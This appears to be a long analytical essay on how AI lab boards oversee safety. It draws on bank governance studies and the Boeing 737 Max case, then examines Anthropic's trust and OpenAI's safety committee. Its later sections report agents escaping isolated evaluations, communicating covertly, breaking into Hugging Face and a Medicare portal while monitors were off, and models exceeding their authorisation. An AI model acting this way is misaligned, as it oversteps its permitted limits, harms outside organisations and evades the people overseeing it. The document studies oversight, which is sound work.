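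Their review of research since 2009 covers more than a dozen other studies, from Spain to Ghana, most of which link board competence to better results. The table does not include Minton and colleagues' work, but it does include another American study, by Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), which Hau and colleagues summarise as linking directors' financial experience to weaker risk management, more bad loans and lower returns.

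The disagreement may be partly about what counts as expertise. A study of 479 American banks by Fernandes and Fich (2023) separates the financial experience directors gained inside the bank from what they gained elsewhere. According to Hau and colleagues' summary, inside experience was associated with stronger capital and less need for government rescue money, while outside experience had no clear effect. Minton and colleagues attributed the differences between their results and an early version of the Fernandes and Fich study to the choice of banks, the factors each team controlled for, and how each measured expertise.

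If Fernandes and Fich are right, general knowledge of finance was worth less than knowledge of the particular bank. A newly appointed AI specialist might similarly need a year or two to learn how a lab runs its tests and whose reports to trust.

Formal expertise can also be in the wrong field. Hau and colleagues quote a journalist's complaint that Credit Suisse, which later collapsed, appointed two non-bankers to its board in 2015: the head of the drug company Roche and a pioneer of self-driving cars.

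Since 2009, German law has required members of bank supervisory boards to have the knowledge and experience their job requires, and the regulator can check. But Hau and colleagues found only slight improvement when they scored the boards again for 2023. They say the regulator has rejected very few candidates, and that the criterion is too soft to give it much power to refuse weak ones.

The American bank results suggest that a director who understands a risk will not necessarily oppose it. These boards may have passed step 2 of the four steps and then decided at step 3 to go ahead. A machine learning researcher on a lab's board might also understand a model's dangers and still support its release, because they expect large benefits or think a rival would release something worse. Directors who answer to a mission and own no stock have different incentives, but a researcher with no financial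 stake can still be enthusiastic about the technology.

### Boeing's board and the 737 Max

Two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, faulty sensor readings caused an automatic control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Stockholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware, arguing that they had failed to oversee safety.

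Claims under Delaware's *Caremark* standard, named after a 1996 case, rarely succeed. Stockholders must show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system of reporting to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a *Caremark* claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The court said that a board must make a good-faith effort to monitor what is "mission critical" to the company.

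In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied that reasoning in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, and let the main claims against Boeing's directors go ahead. She was deciding whether the stockholders had a case to argue, so she took their detailed allegations as true. On that basis:

- No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk.
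- The directors did not discuss safety regularly, and no procedure required management to report on it.
- Management reported when it chose to, and mostly passed on good news. Warning signs that managers had seen did not reach the directors.
- Employees with concerns about safety had no channel to the board.

She also found that the stockholders had adequately alleged that the directors ignored a warning after the first crash, when they accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe.

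The main problem here was weak reporting. In the model, r was low because the board had never demanded better reporting. The directors shared the blame that the information explanation usually puts on executives. They could have set up a safety committee and required regular reports at any time.

Boeing's board included people who knew the industry. David Calhoun had run General Electric's aircraft engine business, Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, and the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, was an aerospace engineer. But running an airline is different from judging the safety of a flight control system. After the first 737 MAX crash, a safety specialist might have asked why a system that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. Boeing is therefore good evidence that industry experience does not make up for poor reporting to the board, but weaker evidence about the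 value of a safety specialist.

The case never went to trial. In November 2021 the parties announced a $237.5 million settlement, which the directors' insurers would pay. The settlement required Boeing to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight, and to set up an ombudsperson programme where employees who did certification work on behalf of the American aviation regulator could raise concerns. Boeing had already created a board committee on aerospace safety in 2019.

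The settlement reflects what the two sides could agree on, and neither it nor later events show which remedy would have prevented the crashes. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 Max in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. By then Boeing had extra expertise on its board and a new channel for some of its staff, but a board with both can still be unaware of a mistake that nobody has reported.

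### Applying these findings to AI labs

Most of the company studies judge directors by profits, share prices or losses, and a wise delay to a model could look like poor performance on any of these measures. The findings of Duchin and colleagues therefore don't show that labs should have fewer outside directors. Their finding that outside directors depend on information that is easy to get probably applies to labs too, because it is hard to see how a director could judge safety without learning about it.

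Their measures of how hard it is for outsiders to learn about a company would not work for safety, however. If many analysts followed a lab and forecast its earnings accurately, it would count as easy for outsiders to understand. But an analyst can forecast a lab's revenue without knowing whether its latest model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested.

Expertise may also be worth less at a lab than at a bank or an aircraft maker, because the methods for judging safety are less settled. If specialists understood only 60% of the signs they saw, instead of the 90% in the model, then with weak reporting and candid executives they would detect 38% of problems, slightly fewer than non-experts with strong rights. But if unsettled methods reduced everyone's understanding in the same proportion, the ranking would not change. The ranking depends on how much more a specialist understands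 than a careful lay director, and nobody has measured this for the evidence that lab boards receive.

The Boeing ruling may carry over most directly, because it concerns directors' duties under Delaware law, which also governs Anthropic. A judge could easily find that the safety of Anthropic's models is mission critical to a company whose stated purpose is to build AI responsibly. Its directors would then have to make a good-faith effort to get regular reports on safety. But a board could meet that standard with reports its members only half understood. Only stockholders could sue to enforce it, most likely after something had gone wrong.

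## Anthropic's trust: information rights and few AI specialists

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest real case to a body of non-experts with strong rights to information. Its trustees can ask the company for almost anything relevant to their purpose, but few have known how to build or test an AI model. Such a body should do fairly well if the information explanation is right, but it should miss problems even when it receives the reports if the expertise explanation is right.

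The share structure around the Trust is now in force. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company sold 956 million shares and its founders sold more than 23 million. Including a private sale of stock to companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, the sales totaled $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal.

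### The right to notice and the right to ask

The trustees have two main information rights. They have a right to notice under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the founding document that every Delaware company files with the state, and a right to request information under their agreement with the company.

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said the trustees must receive notice of "certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business". Morley and colleagues, its lawyers, described the right as "advance notice" of key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. The word "advance" matters because trustees who hear about a decision afterwards can do little except replace the directors who made it.

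Neither account lists the actions or gives the number of days. A few days would let the trustees call the directors, while two months would let them get outside advice and perhaps change the board before it acted.

The lawyers' version also covers only board actions. Executives and their staff make most of the decisions that matter for safety, such as how to train a model, how thoroughly to test it, and whether a strange result is worth worrying about. These decisions are board actions only if the directors vote on them. A trustee who relied on notice alone might learn that Anthropic planned to merge with another company but not that a model had failed a safety test.

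The right to ask is much broader. Morley and colleagues say it covers any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. "Resources" could include time with Anthropic's engineers or money for an outside adviser, although the lawyers do not discuss this. They say the company can refuse for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and far exceeds the benefit to the Trust.

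These exceptions would rarely cover an existing report on a safety test, since such reports seldom contain customers' secrets and sending a copy costs nothing. But some of the best evidence about how a model behaves after release comes from customers' conversations with it, which the company could call confidential. The cost exception could also matter if the trustees wanted a new test. If executives decide whether an exception applies, they still control part of what the trustees learn.

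The Trust is also a stockholder, and Delaware law lets stockholders inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. Since the law changed in 2025, those records have mainly been formal ones, such as board minutes and the papers directors received. That would exclude most of a lab's raw test results, but minutes and board papers are what trustees would need to work out whether their directors had seen a warning and how they responded.

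If Anthropic breached these rights, the trustees could sue as parties to the agreement, and a Delaware court could undo a corporate act that violated the certificate. Morley and colleagues describe enforcement only of the Trust's own rules, which they say the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce. In practice the trustees would probably threaten to replace directors before going to court, but they could do neither unless they knew that the company had withheld information.

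### How much the public could check

AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the labs' safety commitments, criticized Anthropic in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* for not publishing the Trust's details or demonstrating that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The author later obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from the state. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the only new information of even moderate importance was the size of the votes needed to change the Trust's terms. The author's concerns all still stood in some form, but the author considered it slightly good news to have found nothing bad in the document.

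An outsider could get the document containing the notice right by requesting it from Delaware. The broader right to ask the company for information depended on a separate agreement, which outsiders knew from the lawyers' summary. The summary leaves out the details that would decide a dispute, such as how quickly the company must answer.

The changes between drafts of the 2026 prospectus are more useful evidence about the Trust's access to information than press accounts, which deal mostly with voting.

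Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts. The first had no special share for the founders and left control with the Trust. A later draft added a Class F share that gave the founders a narrow majority of the general vote. This is clearly an action that could significantly alter the company, so if the notice right works as the lawyers described it, the trustees knew about it beforehand.

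The trustees may also have agreed to the founders' share. Under the 2023 terms, changes that materially altered the Trust's rights needed the trustees' consent, unless enough stockholders voted to proceed without it. Whether the founders' share altered those rights is debatable. The Trust still elects a majority of the board, but another holder now also has a great deal of power. A trustee would have needed to understand corporate control, but not AI, to see what was at stake.

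### What company policy added

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the tests and safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. The version that Anthropic adopted in October 2024 gave the Trust more than the notice right did. When a model might have reached a dangerous level of ability, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan, another founder) decided whether to go ahead. If they decided to proceed, they first had to send the board and the Trust their decision, the report on the model's abilities, and any feedback on that report from inside and outside the company.

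This was a good rule for a body of non-experts because it required executives to supply technical evidence before they acted, without being asked. The feedback may have been the most valuable part, since a lay trustee who cannot tell which of two experts is right can still see that they disagree and ask why the company sided with one of them.

But two founders had already made the decision by the time the papers arrived. The trustees would have read the evidence alongside management's conclusion, and someone without technical depth would find it hard to disagree. A specialist could have looked at the tests first and asked whether they were hard enough to justify any conclusion.

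The rule was also company policy, which Anthropic could rewrite without amending the certificate or its agreement with the trustees. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, so we can't tell from the 2024 wording what executives have owed the trustees since then.

The trustees may learn a good deal more by talking to people. Part of their role is to advise the board and the leadership, and they need to hear about plans to give useful advice on them. While relations are good, these conversations can be better than a formal right to information. But they are also the first thing a chief executive could cut back after a disagreement, because the company offers them as a courtesy and the trustees cannot insist on them.

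Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards gives some reason to expect executives to be open with trustees who cannot dismiss them, since executives have less to lose by confiding in such trustees. But the trustees can replace directors who can dismiss the chief executive, so dismissal remains a more distant threat. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, could imagine a crisis like OpenAI's happening at Anthropic too.

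### The trustees

The table lists the original trustees and three the Trust has added since. It gives the posts they held when they joined, except for Ben Bernanke, who is listed with the post he is best known for.

| Trustee | Post | Main field | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health | Anthropic's board |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Global health and poverty | Anthropic's board |
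| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | National security and technology policy | Anthropic's board |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | AI alignment and safety testing | Anthropic's board |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Running nonprofits | Anthropic's board |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | National security | Serving trustees |
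| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Law and international affairs | Serving trustees |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Economics | Serving trustees |

Christiano is the only one of the eight whose career was in AI research. METR, which later evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, began as a team at his Alignment Research Center, so he knew how such tests worked and knew the people who ran them. His knowledge would have been unusually useful because he had sources of information that did not pass through Anthropic's executives.

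Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. For more than a year, until Fontaine joined in June 2025, the Trust had two empty places and three trustees, none of them an AI specialist. During that period, the three trustees appointed Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board.

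It is hard to tell whether Christiano's presence changed how the Trust behaved, because its powers changed at about the time he left. While he was a trustee, it could elect only one of five directors, and he had gone by the time it could choose a majority. Any inaction in 2023 could have been due to the Trust's limited power, while any inaction now could be because nobody on it can interpret the evidence.

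### The directors they chose

Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board in May 2025. Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reports that Shah said the Trust had picked him for his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. He had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education. Someone could know a great deal about these subjects and still be unable to tell whether a particular model is safe.

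Hastings trained as a computer scientist, and his first company made tools for finding faults in software. He has also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, so he has seen how large technology companies brief their directors. Kreps helped create Kafka, a widely used system for moving data between programs, and went on to run the company Confluent. Both could probably follow an engineer's explanation better than most directors, but neither made his career in testing AI models.

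The Trust next appointed Chris Liddell, in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, whose appointment was announced on 14 April according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. The two now make up the board's safety and risk committee. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors before he worked in the White House. His background should help him get documents out of a large organisation, and Narasimhan's should help him weigh evidence about harm. Neither can judge a safety evaluation without help, and if one is away, the committee is down to one person.

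The Standard reports that Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director, a role that may matter more for the board's access to information than his own knowledge does. According to Financial Express, the board's chair is Daniela Amodei, who is also the company's president. A chair normally settles the agenda, so one of the executives the board oversees has a large say in what it discusses. Companies usually balance this by appointing a lead independent director, who can propose agenda items and hold meetings without executives present. How well this works depends on how often Hastings uses these powers.

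Having two bodies of outsiders may not make up for the shortage of specialists, because both would probably hear the same explanation from the same executives. Suppose that a lay director and a lay trustee would each understand half of the warnings that reach the board. If they judged the evidence independently, only a quarter of the warnings would be missed by both. But if the executives' explanation was reassuring and wrong, the trustee would be likely to accept it for the same reason the director did. A single specialist in either body could help more than another layer of lay members, because a specialist would be less likely to make the same mistake.

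### Is the mix of trustees a good one?

thezvi's complaint that the Trust is a good governance body but not an AI safety body fits this list of names. Anthropic would not describe it as a complaint, since it chose breadth on purpose. When it announced Cuéllar's appointment, Anthropic said that the Trust's composition reflects the likely effects of AI on global health, international security and society as a whole.

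Anthropic gave a similar reason for choosing Bernanke. Daniela Amodei said that AI may have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history, and that his judgment would help the company anticipate its effects on workers and economies. In the same announcement, Anthropic called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Bernanke is very well qualified to advise a company about AI's economic effects, but his qualifications for checking how it develops AI are less obvious.

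Bernanke's experience at the Federal Reserve is still relevant, because the Fed supervises banks whose staff know far more about their own products than their supervisors do. He has also seen confident expert judgments go wrong, including his own in March 2007, when he told Congress that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. That experience might make him harder to reassure than a specialist who has never been badly wrong in public.

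Anthropic can also argue that trustees do not need to do the directors' work. They choose directors and can remove them, which mainly requires judging people. They will also face questions about money. The Tech Portal puts the company's spending commitments, chiefly for computing capacity, at roughly $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If the trustees want to delay a model, executives may tell them that the company cannot afford it, a claim that an economist could test much better than an alignment researcher could.

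This is a good case for having an economist on the Trust, but it does not justify having no specialist in safety evaluation. The trustees could give one of the five places to such a specialist and still have four for health, security, law and economics. Anthropic seemed to accept this in 2023, when it named AI safety first among the trustees' fields and appointed Christiano. The 2026 prospectus names the same fields, according to NDTV Profit, but none of the three later trustees in the table comes from AI safety research.

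Anthropic's definition of the Trust's job also makes the gap more important. In 2023 it said it expected the trustees to deal with long-range issues and extreme events rather than day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their role would include, for instance, making sure that leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks when they might prefer to be first to market. But a model release is ordinary commercial business unless the model is unsafe, in which case it may be an extreme event. To know whether a release was their concern, the trustees would have to understand the test results or trust somebody who did.

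thezvi raises another reason to want a specialist. On his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI systems help build better ones, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. He also thinks that the filing plays down the dangers. He is much more worried about AI than most readers of a prospectus are, so he was always likely to find its warnings too mild. But if he has described the plan correctly, the trustees will have to decide how far to rely on a model that is helping to design its own successor. Very little in central banking or global health prepares anyone for that.

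The trustees could fill part of the gap in expertise without appointing anyone. They have a right to request resources, which they could use to hire an adviser who answers only to them, and the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to accept may eventually help too. Both would help most if at least one trustee knew enough to tell them what to look for.

### Two events in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic changed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Later that year the public learned that Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during evaluations. Both events are good tests of the Trust because one was a company decision and the other was something that went wrong.

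The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy required the board to approve any change to the policy in consultation with the Trust. If Anthropic followed this rule, the trustees knew about the new pause commitment before it took effect. They did not need technical expertise to notice that Anthropic was changing its promise about when it would pause, but a specialist could have judged better whether the reasons for the change were sound.

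On that assumption, the information explanation helps little here. The duty to consult the trustees gave them no veto, so they either accepted the change or objected without success. If they accepted it because they found the company's reasons convincing, critics who dislike the result disagree with the trustees' judgment. If they objected, the power explanation looks better. The trustees could have objected in writing without anyone's permission, and a written objection would show which happened.

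The trustees' rights did not guarantee that they would hear about the break-ins before the public did. The notice right, at least as the lawyers describe it, covers actions by the board, and a model attacking an outside organisation during an evaluation is not one. The right to ask would have helped only if a trustee had already suspected something. The 2024 reporting rule covered decisions to go ahead with a model, not accidents. The trustees would have depended on an executive or a director choosing to tell them.

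The safety and risk committee had a stronger claim to be told. Its members are directors, who can inspect the company's records. The Boeing ruling also suggests that directors of a company like Anthropic must try in good faith to get regular reports on safety. Whether the system worked depends on when staff realised what the models had done, and when Narasimhan, Liddell and the trustees each heard about it.

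A delay of a day or two while engineers checked the facts would be harmless. If staff knew for weeks before the committee did, that would strongly support the information explanation. If the committee heard at once and dismissed the problem as a fault in the test set-up, its lack of expertise would be a more likely cause. If nobody at Anthropic noticed for a long time, executives would have had no warning to pass on. But a director with some knowledge of safety testing might still have prevented the trouble by asking beforehand whether the test environment was properly cut off from the internet, and who had checked.

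In Narasimhan's industry, companies must report certain safety problems to the regulator without being asked, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. When a patient in an American drug trial has a serious and unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused, the company running the trial has 15 days to report it, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

Anthropic could add a similar rule to its agreement with the trustees, requiring executives to tell them within a week whenever a model harms an outside party or enters a system without permission. Trustees could receive such a report, and notice if it was late, without technical expertise, but they would need that expertise, or an adviser who had it, to assess a later claim by the company that it had fixed the problem.

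## OpenAI's safety committee: AI specialists and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the specialists that Anthropic's Trust lacks. A machine learning professor chairs it, one of its members helped define the field of AI alignment, and it can stop the release of a model. If lab boards fail mainly because their members lack technical depth, this committee should do better than most. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got into other organisations' computer systems.

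### How the committee became independent

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". According to Fortune (2024), the first directors on the committee were Sam Altman, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. OpenAI also gave seats to five of its technical and policy leaders.

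The committee's original members knew a great deal about OpenAI, but some of them were checking their own work. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent committee of outside directors. Altman was no longer a member, as The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* notes, and the employees also left. The committee became more independent but lost their inside knowledge. Zico Kolter, who had joined the board a month earlier, became the committee's chair.

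The table lists the four members OpenAI named then, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026.

| Member | Background | Role on the Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment and model evaluation | Non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Software engineer; chief executive of Quora | Director |
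| Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Director |
| Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former general counsel of Sony | Director |

Kolter's research is close to the committee's work. He co-wrote a widely cited 2023 paper showing that automated methods could find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training, and he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. He and Christiano are the committee's only AI specialists and its only members without a vote on the board of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. They therefore owe no duty to its stockholders, but they have to persuade the other committee members because they can't vote on the board.

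### Power over releases

The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and both insisted on keeping the committee under the nonprofit. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

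The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send this contract to the attorney general but has not published it. Not For Private Gain points out that the company has never explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell how many of the Group's decisions need the committee's approval.

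The committee's remit covers "model development and deployment", which should include training and testing. But the only measure the terms specify is halting a release, and the intrusions of 2026 happened during training and testing, before the models involved were due for release. A committee that acts mostly at the final review would address such problems late.

Neither agreement requires the committee to have a technical member. The memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but a later chair could be a lawyer or a banker.

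Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is evidence against the power explanation, at least for ordinary decisions. It also suggests that technical depth was useful, because one would hope a specialist would ask for more data before a review. But the models involved, the reasons for the delays and their length are not public. A short delay to run more tests harms the company far less than losing its chief executive, so we cannot infer from Kolter's experience whether the committee could win a dispute over a major product.

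### What the members may see

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the SSC's chair, Kolter, may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees. He must receive everything the Group's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. This right is firm, but it depends on what executives send to the directors. If the directors aren't told about an incident, this clause doesn't entitle Kolter to be told about it either.

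Only the chair has this right. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman see the Group's papers because they are directors of the Group. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's observer seat along with his appointment, but did not say which papers he would get. The agreements do not provide for his seat.

The Foundation as a whole has a broader right, which may be more useful. The Group must provide, without charge, the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including access to models, advanced research and employees. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board makes the final decision, not OpenAI's executives. Anthropic, by contrast, can refuse some of its trustees' requests because of cost or confidentiality.

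With that right, the SSC could have its own analysts read incident reports every day. But in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, although the Foundation had hired people to run its grants. Kolter can probably understand any safety report that OpenAI produces, but he and the committee's other members all serve part-time, which limits how much he can read.

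The two boards overlap, so most directors who asked for more staff would be asking a company they help to run. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, also lead companies that OpenAI's website features as customers.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have lost sight of the Foundation's oversight role. That reading may be a little harsh, since he had been asked whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, but he didn't mention the nonprofit's power to stop a release.

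### Why Christiano joined

The Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026. The same day, he gave his reasons for joining in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He thinks AI systems may soon be able to do all the research needed to improve AI, in which case each improvement could speed up the next. He also worries that training agents to maximize reward might lead them to seek power and cover their tracks. Recent incidents suggested to him that this danger was not just theoretical.

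He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He stressed that these figures were his own beliefs and did not come from a precise model. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it did what the situation required.

Christiano makes only modest claims about what expertise can add, saying he hopes to "help provide expertise and assistance in a critical moment". He writes that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which implies that his presence on the committee should not reassure them.

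Christiano also says developers could improve their safeguards, slow down if necessary, share evidence about risk, and work towards common standards. Technical expertise helps most with judging the safeguards. Slowing down also requires authority, and the company may not want to share its evidence. Christiano notes that many researchers and leaders at OpenAI already worry about AI improving itself too quickly. If so, the committee and the executives may agree about the danger but disagree about what to do, and adding another specialist would not settle the disagreement.

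Christiano still advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal covers only his government work, so he can still vote on OpenAI's models in the SSC. It protects the government's tests from a conflict of interest, but he will probably learn less from them than he used to.

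His appointment also helps OpenAI meet its late-October deadline for a second Foundation-only director. He satisfies Delaware's wording, but California's wording requires "at least one current" director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. On a strict reading, "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which would rule him out. Moving an existing director off the Group's board would also have separated the two boards more than adding a new person.

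### What is known about each incident

The table gives the public record of two intrusions by OpenAI's agents and of OpenAI's decision in September to shelve a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Event | When staff knew | When executives knew | When the SSC knew | What the SSC did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July | Warning signs from May; the attack itself about a week late | By 21 July | Date not public | Was to oversee the investigation |
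| Access to a Medicare portal, June | By 12 August | Date not public | Not public | Not public |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Date not public | By late September | Not public | Not public |

The gaps in the last two columns are frustrating because this committee could provide unusually good evidence. Separating a lack of information from a lack of expertise normally requires imagining a specialist reading the directors' papers, but at OpenAI a specialist chaired the committee. If Kolter received a clear warning in May or June and did nothing, a lack of technical depth is unlikely to be the reason, whereas if no warning reached him, he had no chance to apply his expertise.

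Christiano had no part in the first two events as a director. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened about two months before he joined, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare portal on the day of his appointment.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to be closed, but they got out and attacked the platform over a weekend in July. About 700 agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. Not For Private Gain has assembled a chronology, partly from OpenAI's own reports, in which staff had seen parts of the problem for two months:

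- On 12 May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another began using an improvised message board. A team noticed such messages as early as that month but did not understand their significance.
- On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The repair happened to wipe the message board, but the agents soon found another way to communicate.
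- After the attack in mid-July, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

There may have been other warnings. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Altman about a German website that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. In it, the senator cited researchers who believed OpenAI had discovered the hijacking by June and cut off the agents' access. He also asked about the SSC.

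Members of Congress were most worried that OpenAI had been slow to notice the intrusion. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman on 31 July that the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". Representative Casar's office also concluded in a letter, based on both companies' disclosures, that OpenAI learned of the intrusion several days after it happened.

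Executives must have known by 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed its role. No public information shows how much any of them had heard about the message board or the June warning, or whether anyone told the SSC about these earlier failures. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

The staff who saw the signs in May and June had better access than any director, and presumably more technical knowledge than most. They still misjudged what they saw. This is awkward for the expertise explanation, because it suggests that capable people with the evidence in front of them can miss its importance. But the responders in June were deciding whether one evaluation could continue. A committee member who heard that supposedly isolated agents were sending each other messages might have asked the broader question of what else they could reach. (This is much easier to see in hindsight.)

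A specialist could also have asked in advance which tests OpenAI was running without monitoring. The company has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check what a model writes while reasoning, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A truthful answer would have exposed this gap before the agents got out. We don't know whether the SSC asked, though it was about as well qualified to do so as a board committee could be, with an AI security researcher as chair and a former head of US Cyber Command as a member.

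### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The internal agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

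*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, by Information Age (2026), uses documents tabled in Australia's parliament to date the incident. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed an Australian government address meant for security tips from the public.

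The intrusion therefore went unreported for 83 days. For up to 54 of those days, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about it, so even candid executives could not have told the directors. For at least the last 29 days, staff knew about it but did not tell Australia.

Jason Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to explain the delay to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I want to begin with an apology." When members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to government ministers, he replied that people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

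If Kwon is right, technical habits contributed to the delay. Security specialists like to understand a flaw before they report it, and they often report it by writing to an address like the one OpenAI used. But here an American company's software had broken into a foreign government's system. A lay director could have seen that ministers needed to hear about it quickly, and Nakasone or Seligman might have seen this sooner than a machine learning researcher.

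So it matters whether the SSC knew in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare incident while reviewing its training after the attack on Hugging Face. A committee overseeing the Hugging Face investigation was well placed to hear about the discovery. If executives knew and kept it from the committee for four weeks, that would support the explanation that the committee lacked information. If the committee knew and did not press for Australia to be told, it made a poor judgment that more technical expertise would probably not have improved. The security team also may not yet have told senior executives.

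Australia's government had a similar problem with its own staff. The agency responsible for Medicare did not see OpenAI's email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

### The Astra models

At the end of September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

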